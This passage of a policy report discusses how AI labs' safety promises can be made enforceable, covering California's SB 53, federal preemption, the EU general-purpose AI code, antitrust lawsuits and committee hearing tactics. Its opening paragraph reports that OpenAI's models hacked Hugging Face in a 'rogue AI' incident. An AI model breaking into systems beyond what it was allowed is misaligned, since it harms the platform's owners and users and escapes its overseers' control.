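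The law also has gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called a mistake. The law defines a reportable incident largely by death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so an alarming break-in may not qualify. Winshell (2025) recounts in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

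OpenAI and other companies lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought OpenAI might want both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder its competitors. DuPont had similarly mixed motives for supporting an end to CFC production. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face incident.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had until 30 September to sign or veto that year's bills. The companies signed the Joint Commitment in Washington the day before that deadline. In December 2026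 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 is useful to a legislator only while it remains in force. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so fully overriding the states would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

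Congress had not passed a federal AI standard by early December 2026, though members had drafted several, including a Senate bill that September. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

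Preemption would matter most if Congress removed the duty to follow a published framework and put nothing equivalent in its place. Companies could then rewrite their frameworks without explaining why. General consumer law might still apply, depending on the wording, but it would cover far fewer of the promises. A committee considering such a bill could keep the promises enforceable by copying that duty into federal law.

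### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The European code works differently because the legal duty comes first. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. It may publish only a summary, so outsiders will see less than the regulator. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act applies to both.

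The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code alone. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting it. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, and allowed another year for models already on the market.

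EU law gives regulators more power than California's SB 53 when a company weakens its framework. Under SB 53, the company has to explain the change but may still comply with the law. Under EU law, it still has a duty to reduce serious risks, and the Commission can judge the new framework inadequate.

### Side effects of making promises binding

None of these enforcement methods works if a commitment is worded vaguely. A regulator can't easily prove that a company has failed to act "responsibly", and even a much more specific clause led to a dispute between OpenAI and The Midas Project.

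Liability can also make companies promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some cited what their competitors might do, and competition alone may explain these changes. Still, when a company must follow its published framework, its lawyers have a good reason to remove the promise that would cost the most to keep.

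A smaller promise can be worth as much as a larger one if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a voluntary promise would bring a benefit of 10 and has a 50% chance of being kept, so its expected value is 5. If making it legally enforceable raises that chance to 80%, the company can shrink the promise by up to 37.5% before the public is worse off, because 6.25 × 0.8 is also 5. This assumes the company cuts every part equally. If it cuts only the part that would matter in an emergency, such as a promise to pause, the loss could be much larger.

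Joint promises carry a further risk, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition unreasonably. Paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They claim the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which would leave customers with worse products for their money. Their evidence includes public statements by the companies' leaders in favour of slowing down.

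That case looks hard to win. Several chief executives can say the same thing in public without having agreed on anything, and companies generally have a right to ask the government for regulation. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

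The risk of a joint promise depends heavily on its content. An agreement to hire outside auditors leaves each company free to compete, while an agreement to delay new models limits what customers can buy. All four defendants (xAI is now part of SpaceXAI) still signed the Joint Commitment 11 days after the lawsuit, which includes no agreement to delay models. A law avoids most of the problem because companies can follow the same rule without agreeing with one another. Where there is no law, a committee can ask each company separately about its commitments and put the answers in a public record.

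### What a committee can ask for at the hearing

A hearing gives legislators a rare opportunity, because the company wants to leave having made a good impression. Members can use it to turn a general promise into something a tracker can record and a regulator can enforce. They can ask for four things:

1. **A date.** "Later this year" is too loose. A good answer names the day by which the measure will work, the countries it will cover and whether it will be on by default.
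2. **A named verifier.** The company should say who will check, what access they will have and whether they can publish bad news without its permission.
3. **A report back.** The company should agree to write to the committee within 30 days of the deadline, enclosing the verifier's findings. The committee should publish the letter, or publish the fact that none came.
4. **A clause that makes the promise law if the company misses it.** The committee can add this to the pending bill while the witness is still saying that the measure is easy to deliver.

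Witnesses often avoid a precise answer by offering to follow up. Members should then send the question in writing, as committees routinely do after hearings, and set a deadline for the reply. The reply puts the witness's exact wording in the record. Lying to Congress about something material is also a federal crime. This can cover a knowingly false claim that a feature already works, but not an honest promise that the company later breaks, so it helps to ask what exists today as well as what will exist next year.

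The fourth request needs the most care because a committee can't make law at a hearing, and both chambers still have to pass the bill. The clause could require large platforms, from 1 September, to block adults from messaging children they don't know, unless the FTC has certified by 1 August that the platforms already do so. It should cover a category of companies, since the Constitution bars Congress from passing a law that punishes a named one. The duty should also take effect if a company stops blocking these messages after certification.

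Australia tried a softer version of this. Its 2021 law on payments for news lets a minister force a platform to bargain with publishers, after considering whether the platform has already made deals with them. Google and Facebook signed deals, and the government did not force either to bargain. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. Ministers did not use their power against it, and that December they proposed a new charge on platforms instead. The threat had produced the payments, but enforcing it depended on a minister being willing to act when a company stopped paying.

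An automatic clause removes that choice, although people can still argue about whether its condition has been met. Under a 2007 American law, a strict efficiency standard for light bulbs would apply from 2020 if the Department of Energy failed to issue an adequate rule in time. The department did not issue one, then declared in 2019 that the standard had not come into force. A new administration reversed that position in 2022, more than two years after the date in the law. The safest clause makes the duty apply unless someone certifies that the company has kept its commitment, so that delay or disagreement doesn't benefit the company.

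Committees could soon try these requests on the Joint Commitment, whose last deadline is 31 January 2027. Once the new Congress has formed its committees, a chair could ask each company separately for the auditor's name, the terms of the auditor's access, the date of its first report and the date the board committee met. A company that has done the work could answer in a page. If a company refuses, the committee will have a specific reason to put the audit requirement into a bill.
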